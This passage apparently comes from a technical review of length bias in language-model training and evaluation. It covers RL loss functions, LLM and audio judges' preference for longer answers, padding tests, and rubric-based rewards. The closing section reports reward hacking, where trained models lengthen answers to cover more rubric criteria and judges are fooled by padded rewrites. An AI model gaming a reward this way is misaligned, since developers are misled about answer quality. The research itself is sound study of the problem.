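They attribute the difference to clipping. GSPO clips whole answers, so it drops many more tokens from the update than GRPO does. Developers also commonly let probabilities rise further than they can fall before clipping begins, which removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and the division favors short ones among them.

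LUSPO multiplies each answer's term by its length to cancel the division by length. On validation problems, answers from a 7-billion-parameter text model averaged 3,940 tokens with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 11,014 and 6,757. Dr. GRPO removes the same division, yet it restrained the growth of answers, while LUSPO made them longer. The results can differ because the division has opposite effects on the length of correct and wrong answers, so its overall effect depends on which of them dominate the update.

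The training problems also affect answer length. The image model's answers collapsed in length under GSPO when it trained only on a broad collection of science questions with images. They grew longer when Liu, Yin and colleagues added math problems that require longer reasoning. Both runs used the same loss function, so the added problems must have caused the difference.

GRPO can also make answers collapse in length. Fatemi and colleagues used it on the four olympiad problems that the model never solved, which had made answers grow under PPO. The model quickly converged to answers of fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group is wrong, all rewards are equal and all advantages are zero, so dividing by length has no effect and only the KL penalty still drives the update.

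Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short answers incur a smaller KL penalty. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO usually averages the penalty over each answer's tokens, and the penalty is zero at the start of training if the policy is identical to the reference model. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a lack of correct answers does not always make answers longer. DAPO leaves out any group in which all answers have the same reward, so it does not train on groups with no correct answer.

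### How much reasoning is useful?

If the loss function causes part of the growth, it should be possible to remove some reasoning without losing accuracy. Fatemi and colleagues tested this by training two reasoning models further with PPO on eight math problems. They tried to choose problems that the models could solve at least occasionally. Correct answers were then common enough for the usual PPO code to favor short ones. Each cell gives the value before and after this training.

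| Benchmark | 1.5B model, tokens | 1.5B model, accuracy | 7B model, tokens | 7B model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 5,674 → 3,220 | 89.4% → 88.1% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6% → 53.1% | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7% → 58.1% |

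The smaller model's answers became 54% shorter on average across the benchmarks, and the larger model's became 40% shorter. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of gains on the multiple-choice science questions in MMLU-STEM. On the three math benchmarks, both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 points. Most of the removed text was therefore unnecessary, though some of it probably helped.

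With LUSPO, by contrast, longer answers came with higher accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% when trained with LUSPO and 76.7% with GSPO, which produced shorter answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra length, which they say gives the model more room to explore. But LUSPO also changes how much each answer counts in training, so length may not be the only reason.

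Their image model fits that explanation poorly. After its answers collapsed under GSPO, it averaged 43.6% on six benchmarks, barely below GRPO's 44.0%. Adding math problems to the training data prevented the collapse but left GSPO's average at 43.6%.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, studied a wider range of lengths. They trained three small models repeatedly, varying only the method and strength of length control. Accuracy often rose with average length up to an intermediate value, then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens per answer. The version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% using more than 12,000.

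The best length varied with the model and the task. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model without a length penalty worked as well as using the best penalty, or slightly better. When the smallest model was trained on code problems, accuracy again peaked at an intermediate length.

Nohara and colleagues then looked at the most common of many answers to each problem. The share of problems on which this answer was correct kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped improving. An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

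| | Correct answers, problem A | Correct answers, problem B | Average accuracy | Problems where the most common answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 90% | 30%, with 60% agreeing on one wrong answer | 60% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer reasoning | 60% | 45%, with the rest scattered | 52.5% | 2 of 2 |

Longer reasoning makes the correct answer the most common one on more problems, but it also spreads more attempts across different wrong answers. In this example, shorter reasoning is therefore better for someone who asks each question once, while longer reasoning is better for someone who samples many answers and keeps the most common one.

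## Do longer answers win when language models are the judges?

LLM judges usually pick the longer of two answers. Developers mostly use these judges to compare chat models on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post, because a program can't check the quality of the answers. People also usually pick the longer answer, often with good reason, because it tends to contain more of what the user wanted. But most LLM judges pick it more often than people do, by margins from about two percentage points to more than eleven. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports almost no relation between length and verdict for 21 judges, but its calculation may have canceled out the effect.

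### How GPT-4 became a judge

Before chat models, most benchmarks used questions with one short, correct answer. Scores on these tests could not distinguish a chat model that people liked from the untuned model it came from. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced two alternatives. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, in eight categories from writing to math. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the answer they prefer. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

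Zheng and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human voters. It agreed with people in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other.

An example in "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" shows why a longer answer may deserve to win. The user asks what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. The untuned model LLaMA-13B gives three short variations on the idea that the money supply increases. Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from it, writes a few sentences each about interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 picks Vicuna's answer, which is several times longer and much better.

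Zheng and colleagues also tested for verbosity bias, but they used lists padded with rephrased copies of the same items rather than ordinary answers.

AlpacaEval appeared in the same year. Its developers did not adjust for length at first, because the human judgments they analyzed showed a similar preference for longer answers. This was reasonable for comparing models that nobody had tuned to the benchmark. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could raise their scores by making answers longer than people would want.

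### Win rates and distinct tokens

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gave early evidence that AlpacaEval scores can closely follow the amount of text in a model's answers. The researchers trained LLaMA models on different collections of instructions and answers, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Win rates for the 13-billion-parameter models ranged from 3.2% to 70.5%. A model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in its answers, so that count alone accounted for about 92% of the variance.

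The correlation is weaker evidence of bias than its size suggests. It compares only about a dozen whole models, not individual answers. The lowest-ranked models were trained on collections of traditional language-processing tasks, which seldom call for a long reply. A model that answers a request for advice in a few words should lose under any sensible judge. The count of distinct tokens also differs from length, since repeating a sentence makes an answer longer without adding distinct tokens. The researchers doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, but they concluded that its preferences do not depend on capability alone.

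They also found a case where the judge and human raters favored different models. On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of human-written and GPT-written answers had a win rate of 48.6%, while a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the human-written data had 43.4%. But when people rated whether each answer was acceptable, the larger model gave acceptable answers more often. Both results can be correct, because an acceptable answer may still be less useful than a fuller one. A developer who looked only at the win rates would have missed the larger model's advantage.

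### Telling a model to write more

A more direct test is to change how much the same model writes. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added one of two instructions to the prompts of several models. The verbose instruction asked for as much detail as possible, and the concise one asked for a brief answer that included the necessary information. The table gives the resulting AlpacaEval win rates.

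| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Every model's answers are compared with GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers, which have a win rate of 50% by definition. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons when told to be detailed and 22.9% when told to be concise. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's score above the 23.6% of the leaderboard's main GPT-4 entry. It barely helped the weakest model, Alpaca 7B, so extra text did not make up for poor answers.

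AlpacaEval calculates length-controlled win rates by fitting a regression that predicts each verdict from the model, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then setting the length term to zero. This narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates to 41.9–51.6%, moved several commercial models with shorter answers up the leaderboard, and raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

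The improvement in the correlation could be due to chance, since a test of the difference gave p = 0.07. The adjusted scores also show that bias did not cause all of the swing in GPT-4 Turbo's win rate. After the adjustment, its verbose answers scored only 1.6 points above the standard ones, but its concise answers still scored 8.1 points below them. The concise answers may have left out something useful, in which case some of their losses were fair.

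### Do judges favor length more than people do?

AlpacaEval's swings don't show how people would have voted on the same answers, but in 2023 Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human preferences on conversations that people had already labeled. People tended to prefer the longer conversation. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they did, but agreed much less often when they preferred the shorter one.

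The accuracy gap was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. For example, if GPT-4 disagreed with people on 15% of the pairs where they chose the longer conversation, it would disagree on about 48% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. Saito and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from human preference data that longer answers usually win, and applied this even where people preferred the shorter one.

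The strength of the preference also depended on the request. In a creative writing test by Saito and colleagues, GPT-4's preference grew steadily with the difference in word count for a blog post about Hawaii and for an email to a professor. For a blog post comparing smartphones, its verdicts varied widely when the difference was small. Saito and colleagues conclude that it is hard to correct verdicts for length afterwards without knowing the pattern for each prompt. AlpacaEval's regression estimates a single length effect per model across all 805 instructions, so the correction may be right on average but too strong or too weak for some kinds of request.

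In a broader comparison, Mikhailov and colleagues asked both human annotators and twelve judges which of two answers was better in relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often eight of the judges favored the longer answer than people did. The last column gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

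| Judge | All languages | English | Verdict unchanged after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +14.5 | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +9.9 | +10.8 | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 | +11.1 | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +9.4 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | −4.4 | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +4.8 | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | +5.0 | 31.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | +0.7 | 41.9% |

Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, appear to favor length slightly less than people do, probably because their judgments are inconsistent. In 45.7% of cases, Qwen2.5-7B chose whichever answer came first, even when the order was swapped. Choosing by position means picking the longer answer half the time across both orders, while people pick it 60.2% of the time. A small model can therefore clearly prefer longer answers on the pairs it really compares and still pick them less often than people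 do overall.

GPT-5 is a more convincing exception. It was consistent, and in English it favored the longer answer 4.4 points less often than people did. English supplies more than half of the benchmark's 2,205 comparisons, but the overall average weights each language equally. GPT-5's largest gap was in Spanish, where it favored the longer answer 12.4 points more often than people did, but that figure comes from only 86 comparisons.

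The judges' average excess also varied by language, from +8.9 points in Spanish and Norwegian to −2.8 in Hindi. Much of this variation comes from the annotators, who favored the longer answer 77.0% of the time in Hindi and 53.6% in Spanish. Judges could therefore choose the longer answer far more often in Hindi without exceeding the human rate. When Mikhailov and colleagues excluded the three judges that most often failed to give a usable verdict, the Hindi figure rose to +0.4. Different people annotated different languages, and the answers came from different models, so these differences may not reflect the languages themselves.

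Ties explain part of the difference between judges and people. Annotators saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of comparisons, while many judges picked a winner anyway. When annotators called a tie on any criterion and a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. For safety, the judges may have given credit for strengths that belong under another criterion, such as a more complete explanation. That cannot explain why the figure was 69.5% for overall quality. The longer answer may have been slightly better in some of these ties, but not by enough to matter to the annotators.

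### Why did 21 judges show almost no preference?

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested judges from nine providers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench's 2,391 human-labeled comparisons, the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103. They conclude that verbosity bias no longer needs to be a main concern when developers validate a judge with a standard pairwise prompt, but they do not claim that it has disappeared for other prompts and tasks. They also switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to judges that reason before choosing.

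The judges matched the human verdict in 79% to 85% of the comparisons where people had a preference. If people tended to choose the longer answer, judges that agreed with them this often should have shown some of the same tendency. Suppose people choose the longer answer in a share p of the pairs and a judge agrees with them in a share a, with disagreements that have nothing to do with length. If we record only which answer is longer and show each pair in both orders, the judge's correlation with length is

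(2a − 1) × (2p − 1)

With a = 0.83 and p = 0.60, the formula gives a correlation of 0.13, more than ten times the highest that Norman and colleagues report. They used the size of the length difference, which would probably lower the figure somewhat, but a drop to 0.01 would be surprising. The formula would give 0.01 only if people chose the longer answer in just under 51% of pairs.

That is possible, because MT-Bench includes math, coding and information extraction, where a longer answer need not be better, and Norman and colleagues do not report how often the human labels favor the longer answer. The judges could also have had a slight preference for short answers that offset the human labelers' preference for long ones, though it would be a strange coincidence if all 21 did.

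Four of the judges also appear in Mikhailov and colleagues' study, where their preferences were easy to detect:

| Judge | Correlation with length, MT-Bench | Excess over people, Mikhailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0103 | +11.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | +6.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +2.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0011 | +9.9 points |

The results for Llama-3.3-70B are the hardest to reconcile. It had the strongest preference for the longer answer among the five judges that Soumik tested on controlled pairs, but its correlation on MT-Bench is close to zero.

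The discrepancy may come from how Norman and colleagues combined the two orders. They showed each pair to the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. They define the length difference as the length of answer A minus that of answer B, but do not say whether they also swapped A and B in this calculation. The table uses the example of a judge that always picks the longer answer and a pair of answers with 300 and 100 tokens. A verdict for the answer shown first is +1, and a verdict for the one shown second is −1.

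| Order shown | Verdict | Length difference, updated after the swap | Length difference, not updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer first | +1 | +200 | +200 |
| Longer answer second | −1 | −200 | +200 |

When a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and always picks the longer one, the correlation between length difference and verdict depends on whether the calculation updates the length difference after the swap. If it does, a positive difference always goes with a positive verdict, and the correlation over many pairs is strongly positive. If it does not, the same difference appears once with +1 and once with −1, so the two cancel and the correlation is exactly zero. Only pairs where the judge picks a different answer after the swap contribute to the correlation.

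This error could happen because Norman and colleagues' measure of position bias requires verdicts recorded by the position of the winning answer, as in the table. Using the same records to measure length bias would cause the cancellation unless the lengths were swapped as well.

The correlations are also smaller than chance would usually produce. With 2,391 independent pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, from sampling alone. All 21 values are about half that size or less. Because the judges mostly give the same verdicts, chance in the one sample could explain all of these low values. But cancellation would also produce values this small for any reasonably consistent judge.

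None of this proves the calculation was wrong. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, and anyone could then repeat the calculation with the lengths in the right order. Without that check, their result does not outweigh the preferences that Mikhailov and colleagues found in some of the same judges.

### Spoken answers

Models that judge spoken answers show a similar preference. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) converted text conversations from Chatbot Arena into speech and had models that process audio choose the better answer. To test for length bias, they selected pairs that people had rated as ties and whose transcripts differed in length by at least five tokens. Every model tested showed a statistically significant preference for the longer answer (p < 0.01 for each).

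Arena visitors had voted on the written answers, not the spoken ones. Listeners can't skim a long answer as readers can, so they might have preferred the shorter answer in some of these pairs. The human ties may therefore understate how much the judges' preferences differ from those of listeners.

Even so, GPT-4o-Audio, one of the judges, produced a ranking of chat models that had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from human votes. Manakul and colleagues give two reasons why the bias had so little effect. First, it mainly affected pairs of similar quality, and only about 20% of the pairs were ties. Second, it did not consistently favor particular chat models. That could change if a developer trained a model to give longer answers, much as asking for more detail raised win rates on AlpacaEval.

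### Answers about images

The differences between judges are larger when the answers describe images. Zou and colleagues measured the accuracy gap for judges of such answers, then tested a correction. Before choosing, the judge rewrites both answers to remove anything that conflicts with the image, merges the rewritten versions into one reference answer, and compares the original answers with it. Each cell gives the value before and after the correction.

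| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy gap by length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 75.8% | 32.9 → 20.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% → 75.1% | 26.7 → 20.4 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% → 71.2% | 25.8 → 20.7 points |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% → 63.1% | 19.3 → 14.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 73.4% | 9.9 → 9.2 points |

Before the correction, Gemini 2.5 Flash was as accurate as GPT-4o, but its gap was less than a third as large. So a judge can match human choices on this benchmark without a strong preference for longer answers.

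The judges seem to have made little use of the images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only one point when Zou and colleagues removed the image. A judge that doesn't check the image cannot tell correct details from invented ones, so the answer with more details looks better. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park that the picture does not show. One model recognized this when asked directly, but as a judge it preferred an answer with a made-up name.

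The correction supports this explanation, because comparing the answers with facts from the image made GPT-4o more accurate and less likely to favor the longer answer. A simpler version, in which GPT-4o first wrote its own answer to use as the reference, reduced the gap further, to 16.9 points. But it lowered accuracy to 65.1%, because the judge rejected correct details that its own answer had left out.

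All these figures depend on the benchmark's human labels, which Zou and colleagues reviewed by hand before the evaluation, changing those they considered mistaken. If most of the changes replaced a longer winner with a shorter one, the judges' preference for length would look stronger than it would against the original labels.

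## Does adding words without content raise a score?

In controlled tests, some older LLM judges scored an answer higher when it was padded, but the newest ones tend to score it lower.

### The repetitive-list test

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new list in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated the repetitive version above the original.

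Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). With so few answers, the 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 2% to 27%, but this is still far below the interval for the other two (73% to 98%). The judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures were not due to always naming a winner.

This result is dated, since developers have replaced all three models several times. The test was also lenient because a judge could pass by calling a tie, even though a reader has good reason to prefer the original to a version that makes every point twice.

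### Equally good answers of different lengths

In 2025, Soumik tested newer judges on 50 controlled pairs, each made up of a base answer and its expansion. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. Each score in the table is a judge's net preference for the longer answer under a basic prompt or one of two more elaborate ones. One of these includes an instruction to analyze the answers step by step. The other adds a list of criteria and shows each pair in both orders.

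| Judge | Basic prompt | 95% interval | Step-by-step prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.19 to +0.69 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.15 to +0.65 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | −0.03 to +0.51 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.32 to +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −0.40 to +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The intervals are for the basic prompt and follow from the number of pairs. If a judge names a winner in a share d of the pairs and has a score of b, the standard error is

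√((d − b²) / 50)

The table assumes that the judges never called a tie (d = 1), which gives the widest intervals. Even so, the scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash would need to have called a tie in at least a fifth of the pairs for its score to be distinguishable from zero, and Claude in about four fifths. The difference between Llama and Claude is too large to be chance.

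A flaw in the pairs matters more than the sample size. In 16 of the 50, the intended expansion came out shorter than the base answer, and Soumik kept these pairs. The longer answer in them is therefore the original, and the rewrite may have lost something. A judge that chose the longer answer in all 16 and had no preference in the other 34 would score +0.32. In the extreme case where Llama also chose the longer answer in all 16, its +0.44 would reflect a net preference for the longer answer of only six verdicts in the other 34.

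A summary passage in the paper describes all five judges as preferring conciseness, but the scores in the table contradict this. The passage appears to be left over from an earlier analysis that counted verdicts by position instead of length.

All five judges usually chose a complete answer over a truncated copy. A judge that only counted words would choose the complete answer every time, so this result does not show that Llama or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favored length, can recognize a complete answer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for the expansions but chose the complete answer in nearly all of the 25 truncated pairs, which suggests that they responded to the missing content.

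That neutrality depended on the prompt. GPT-4o and Claude both moved toward the longer answer under the two elaborate prompts, GPT-4o by a net 15 or 16 verdicts out of 50. Soumik suggests that these prompts may make the longer answer look more thorough.

### Typed decision models and the judges of 2026

The newest test also covers typed decision models, a new kind of judge. A typed decision model receives a text and a question with a fixed set of allowed answers, such as "Assistant A is better" and "Assistant B is better", and returns only a probability for each answer, with no explanation. Most are language models fine-tuned to return these probabilities. They resemble reward models but can compare two responses directly, whereas a reward model typically scores each response separately.

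*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight typed decision models with seven LLM judges. The typical LLM judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much per judgment as the typical typed decision model and took six times as long. If the lower price of typed models leads developers to automate many more judgments, any bias in those models will affect more decisions.

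The length test used 500 math and science questions from CALM, an existing benchmark of judge biases. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo had written two answers, both meant to be correct, but one was clear and coherent and the other was harder to follow. For example, the worse answer to a problem about the price of a pen works out the price of a magazine with "boom, you got the mag price". GPT-4-Turbo then padded one of the two answers with on-topic but redundant sentences. Every judge had instructions to ignore length.

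CALM pads only the worse answer. This test can expose a judge that rewards padding, but a judge that penalizes padding will look perfect on it. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer. The table gives the share of verdicts that favored the better answer.

| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
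| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Typed decision models (median) | 99% | 99% | 94% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored whichever answer was padded. All five LLM judges from 2026 penalized padding, and their accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points when the better answer was padded. On CALM's original version of the test, these five judges would have appeared unaffected by length.

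The typed decision models varied more. D1, a model from Liquid AI, fell from 99% to 85% when the better answer was padded, while Perplexity Decider fell by only a point. Clef Flash shifted in the same directions as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by less. It fell from 92% to 86% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 97% when the better one was. Perplexity Decider and the larger Clef model are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, but they lost about 1 and 6 points, while Qwen itself lost 10. The way developers turn a language model into a judge can therefore change how it responds to padding.

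Padding can also shift a typed decision model's probabilities without changing its verdict. In 21% of the cases where padding the better answer left the verdict the same, that answer's probability still moved by more than 10 percentage points. This would matter to a developer who used the probability as a reward in training.

Lukassen and colleagues count the penalty for padding as a bias, but some of it may be deserved. The two answers to each question were meant to be equally correct and complete, so the better one was better mainly because it was clearer, and the prompt that produced it asked for concise language. Padding removes some of that advantage, so a person might also prefer the untidy short answer to the tidy padded one. The judges also tended to change their verdicts on the same questions. When padding the better answer changed the verdict of one 2026 LLM judge, it changed another's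 46% of the time, compared with 10% on the remaining questions. Some of the padded versions may really have been worse. The researchers did not have people rate them, so the test does not show how much of the penalty is a mistake.

The results show that padding rarely makes a 2026 judge choose a clearly worse answer. Padding a clearer answer often makes these judges reject it, so they would probably choose the shorter of two equally good answers that differ only in padding.

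### Repetition, filler and elaboration

The tests add different kinds of text, which partly explains why their results differ. Suppose an answer says that a vaccine trains the immune system to recognize a virus. Repetition restates this point, in the same words or new ones. Filler adds phrases that make no point, such as "it is important to note that". Elaboration adds an explanation, an example or background, for instance that the measles vaccine contains a weakened form of the virus.

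Repetition is the clearest case, because it makes an answer longer without making it more informative. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges in several languages, appends copies of sentences already in the answer. A program can do this without a language model, which might improve the answer while rewriting it. Zheng and colleagues used lists that repeated every point in new words, which is harder to detect.

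Lukassen and colleagues padded solutions with a mix of rephrased repetition and filler, using a prompt that ruled out new information. Current LLM judges from several developers evidently detect both kinds of padding, at least in short solutions to math and science problems. GPT-4o was close to neutral toward padding in this test and in Soumik's.

Results on elaboration are less consistent. Soumik's expansions were meant to add detail without adding facts, but that distinction is hard to maintain, because explaining why a step works may help the reader without adding a new fact. Three of Soumik's five judges leaned toward these expansions, but the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on math problems gave correct solutions lower scores after a rewrite that added explanation and context.

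Elaborating a worse answer can greatly increase the error rates of small judges. In an experiment from *BiasScope*, a language model rewrote the worse answer in each pair to exploit a preference for length, expanding it from about 200 tokens to 400. The error rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge rose from 34.7% to 65.7%. When the researchers truncated the rewritten answers to about their original length, the error rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%. Rewriting alone was therefore not enough to raise the error rates, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because truncation can also remove an answer's conclusion, which is a good reason to reject it.

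For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science graduate students checked whether a language model had made 250 answers worse by making them wordier. Three students compared each answer with its original, rating four aspects of quality on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". In a test of whether judges overrate length, it is just as important to check that the edits have not made the answers better.

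### Passing on natural answers and failing on controlled pairs

A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers can still be easily misled by length. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested this with pairs of answers that people had labeled. They had a language model make the better answer less wordy and the worse one wordier, then counted how many of a scorer's correct verdicts became wrong.

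| Scorer | Accuracy on original pairs | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 89.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| Reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 84.2% | 15.5% |
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.5% | 38.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, but the rewrites reversed nearly three times as many correct verdicts from o4-mini as from Claude. The two reward models differed in a similar way.

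Some of the changed verdicts may be correct, because shortening the better answer can remove something useful. To limit this, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers and kept only the 291 of 500 pairs where its verdict still matched the human label. This filter may have removed some of the hardest cases, since Gemini 2.5 Pro itself favored longer answers in Soumik's test. Any pair it misjudged because of length would have been dropped, which would make the rates in the table too low.

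Results on natural and controlled pairs differ mainly because ordinary answers usually differ in quality, and a small preference for length can change the verdict only when two answers are close in quality. Suppose a judge measures quality perfectly but adds a bonus of 0.05 to the longer answer's score. If quality differences between ordinary answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to length, the judge picks the longer answer in 52% of ordinary pairs, a correlation of 0.04 between length and verdict. A few hundred pairs would be too few to distinguish that from zero. On controlled pairs of equal quality, the scores differ only by the bonus, so the same judge picks the longer answer every time.

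Real judges are noisier than this, but Lukassen and colleagues' results for typed decision models fit the explanation. Across most of their tests of irrelevant changes, including padding, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model had given its original choice a probability below 60%, compared with 3% when that probability was above 90%.

A judge's preferences can also cancel out on natural answers, for instance if it marks long answers down for rambling and up for length. Controlled pairs also tend to differ more in length than natural ones, and Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer answer clearly more often than humans did only when the length difference was large. A simpler explanation for the near-zero correlations that Norman and colleagues reported on MT-Bench may be an error in combining the two answer orders.

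The result on controlled pairs matters most when a developer uses the judge to compare answers of similar quality. A bonus of 0.05 is unlikely to change the ranking of two chat models if one is much better, but it could decide the ranking of two versions of the same model that differ mainly in wordiness. It could also affect training, when the judge compares several similar answers from one policy.

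Claude Sonnet 4 showed no preference for Soumik's expansions, yet it chose the longer answer more often than people did on Mikhailov and colleagues' natural pairs. Longer natural answers usually contain more details, and a judge that doesn't reward filler can still reward those details more than people would, which a test that only adds filler cannot detect.

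## Do detailed rubrics stop judges from paying for length?

A rubric lists what a good answer should include or avoid, so the judge checks specific points instead of forming an overall impression, and repeating a point doesn't raise the score. But many rubrics give most of their weight to things an answer should include, and a longer answer can include more of them. Training on rubric rewards has made some models' answers almost four times as long and cut others' by about half. Rubric design seems to explain much of the difference.

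### How criteria become a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the reward. Criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets gₖ to 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and to 0 if it does not:

R = (Σ wₖ gₖ over positive criteria + Σ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) over negative criteria) / Σ |wₖ| over all criteria

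An invented rubric for the question "How does a vaccine work?" shows how this can favor length. The last two columns give the weight each answer receives.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that a vaccine trains the immune system | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mentions antibodies | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions memory cells | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions common side effects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
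| Advises talking to a doctor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains a false statement | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The long answer contains a false statement and still scores higher. Each new point can raise the score, and only the last criterion can lower it. After the first false statement, additional ones don't lower the score further. Someone who only wants to know how vaccines work may not need the advice to see a doctor, but no criterion penalizes it.

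The policy does not see the rubric during training, so an answer that touches on everything the rubric might list will tend to score higher than a focused one. Some scoring guides for school essays also give higher marks for elaboration.

### Answers grew as coverage rose

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions from RubricHub, a collection with rubrics written by language models. The questions they analyzed have about 26 criteria each. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, it grew from 2,067 to 3,444.

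Only one kind of criterion benefited:

| | Asks for something to be present | Asks for something to be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rubric weight | 90.2% | 8.6% |
| Satisfied before training | 27.6% | 51.6% |
| Satisfied after training | 42.5% | 49.6% |
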